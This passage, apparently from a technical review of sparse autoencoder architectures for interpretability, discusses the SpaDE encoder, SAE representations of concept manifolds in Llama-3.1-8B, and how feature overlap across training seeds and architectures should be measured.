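Hindupur and colleagues tested both predictions on artificial data. They first made clusters of points in two dimensions, with some clusters farther from the origin than others. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had latents that identified a linearly separable cluster perfectly, but their F1 scores never exceeded 0.5 on a cluster that wasn't linearly separable. TopK SAEs did somewhat poorly on both kinds of cluster.

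They then made five clusters that filled 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 of 128 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for the larger clusters and explained most of the variance in nearly all of them.

To show that a design can avoid both problems, they built an SAE called SpaDE. Each of its latents has a prototype, a point in activation space, and

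$$f = \text{sparsemax}\big(-\lambda\,\|x-w_i\|_2^2\big)$$

where $w_i$ is the prototype of latent $i$. Sparsemax turns the negative distances into numbers that add up to one and sets most of them to zero. A latent therefore fires near its prototype, and the number of active latents can vary. In the example of three concepts on a line, a latent with its prototype at 1 could fire on the middle concept alone.

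SpaDE identified both kinds of cluster perfectly. It also had the most accurate latents for parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, and for ten classes of object in the image model DINOv2.

The experiments show that an encoder's shape can determine which concepts it isolates, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary SAEs on language models. Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE around the two properties they then tested. They studied only mutually exclusive concepts, such as noun and verb, whereas a token in a language model has many features at once. The SAEs for DINOv2 had only 200 latents. They also don't present SpaDE as the best design for every purpose. SpaDE was one of the eight types in the Othello comparison, where a Gated SAE was the best at helping to detect illegal moves.

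The argument also only partly separates the six main architectures, because after training every design except TopK uses fixed thresholds and so has flat boundaries. Different encoder shapes can't explain why Matryoshka and BatchTopK learn different features, since the two differ only in their training loss.

### Concepts that form curves

Some concepts correspond to a curve or surface of activations, called a manifold, rather than to a single direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found manifolds in Llama-3.1-8B for concepts that vary continuously, such as age, temperature and color. Nearby values of each concept had nearby activations. The days of the week also had this kind of structure, and moving an activation gradually from Wednesday to Thursday gradually changed the model's predictions.

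They describe several ways for an SAE to represent a manifold. It can capture the manifold with a small group of latents that jointly represent every point, or tile it with latents that each cover one stretch. It can also mix the two, which they call dilution, with many redundant latents firing and few of them specific.

They prove that capture is possible under strict conditions. The manifold has to lie in a space of $k$ dimensions spanned by exactly $k$ decoder vectors, the reconstruction has to be good, and the similarity $\mu$ between any two decoder vectors has to satisfy

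$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1}$$

For a loop in a plane, $k$ is 2 and the similarity between any two decoder vectors must be below 1/3. For a manifold in four dimensions, the limit is 1/7. A dictionary with many split features will often break this condition. The proof also assumes an ideal method for choosing the activations, which a real encoder only approximates.

Bhalla and colleagues then trained SAEs with 512 latents on artificial mixtures of known manifolds in 128 dimensions. The SAEs captured the manifolds best with about four active latents. With fewer, they split each manifold among unrelated groups of latents, and with many more, they showed dilution. Changing only the sparsity therefore changed the kind of features the SAEs learned.

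This makes low overlap between two dictionaries harder to interpret. Suppose two SAEs each represent a loop with three decoder vectors 120 degrees apart, with one set rotated 60 degrees from the other. The highest cosine similarity between latents from the two SAEs is cos 60° = 0.5. Counting matches at the usual threshold of 0.7 would give zero shared features, although both sets span the same plane and either could reconstruct every point on the loop.

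Like Gerasimov and colleagues, Bhalla and colleagues suggest that such equivalent descriptions explain some of the instability between seeds. Two architectures could differ for the same reason.

### Overlap between architectures

No published study seems to have measured whether two architectures share fewer features than two seeds of the same architecture. Such a study would need at least two seeds of each architecture, matched on language model, layer, dictionary size, L0 and training data.

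The overlap between SAEs trained with different seeds would be the baseline for comparing architectures, but it varies a lot. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared SAEs with different seeds and found matches for 92% of latents in dictionaries of 512, 87% in dictionaries of 4,096 and 54% in dictionaries of 32,768. The largest dictionaries also had twice as many active latents. If two architectures shared 55% of their latents, that would be far below the baseline for the smaller dictionaries but about equal to it for the largest.

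Training also affects whether SAEs appear to learn the same features. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* reports that in SAEs with 2,048 latents, trained on about 100 million activations, 31% of latents had a match across seeds at a threshold of 0.9. When the same kind of SAE was trained over and over on the same 12,288 activations, only 0.3% did. Two architectures trained that way would appear to share almost no features, whatever their designs.

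The baseline match rate between seeds also depends on the architecture. Delisle and Tan found that it was 47% for TopK SAEs on GPT-2. If 45% of a TopK SAE's latents had a match in a ReLU-L1 SAE, TopK's own instability across seeds could explain nearly all of the mismatch, but a match rate of only 20% would clearly show that the architecture had changed which features the SAE learned.

We would most expect Matryoshka to reduce absorption, but comparing only decoder vectors could miss this change. A general latent such as "starts with S" can keep its direction under absorption, so it would count as a perfect match. A "short" latent that has absorbed the general direction has a similarity of $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.707$ to a clean "short" latent, which still passes the usual threshold. It would therefore help to also check whether matched latents fire on the same tokens.

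*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) provides some indirect evidence by comparing the effects of individual latents in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs of the same width on an early layer of Gemma-2-2B. Intervening on JumpReLU latents did slightly more damage to the model (rank correlation 0.20, p = 0.036). Two JumpReLU SAEs with different training recipes differed much more clearly, with median damage of 2.06 and 0.51 on a base-2 logarithmic scale. The paper suggests that this is partly because only one recipe fixes the length of the decoder vectors. Length affects the strength of an intervention, so even this larger gap doesn't show that the two SAEs learned different features.
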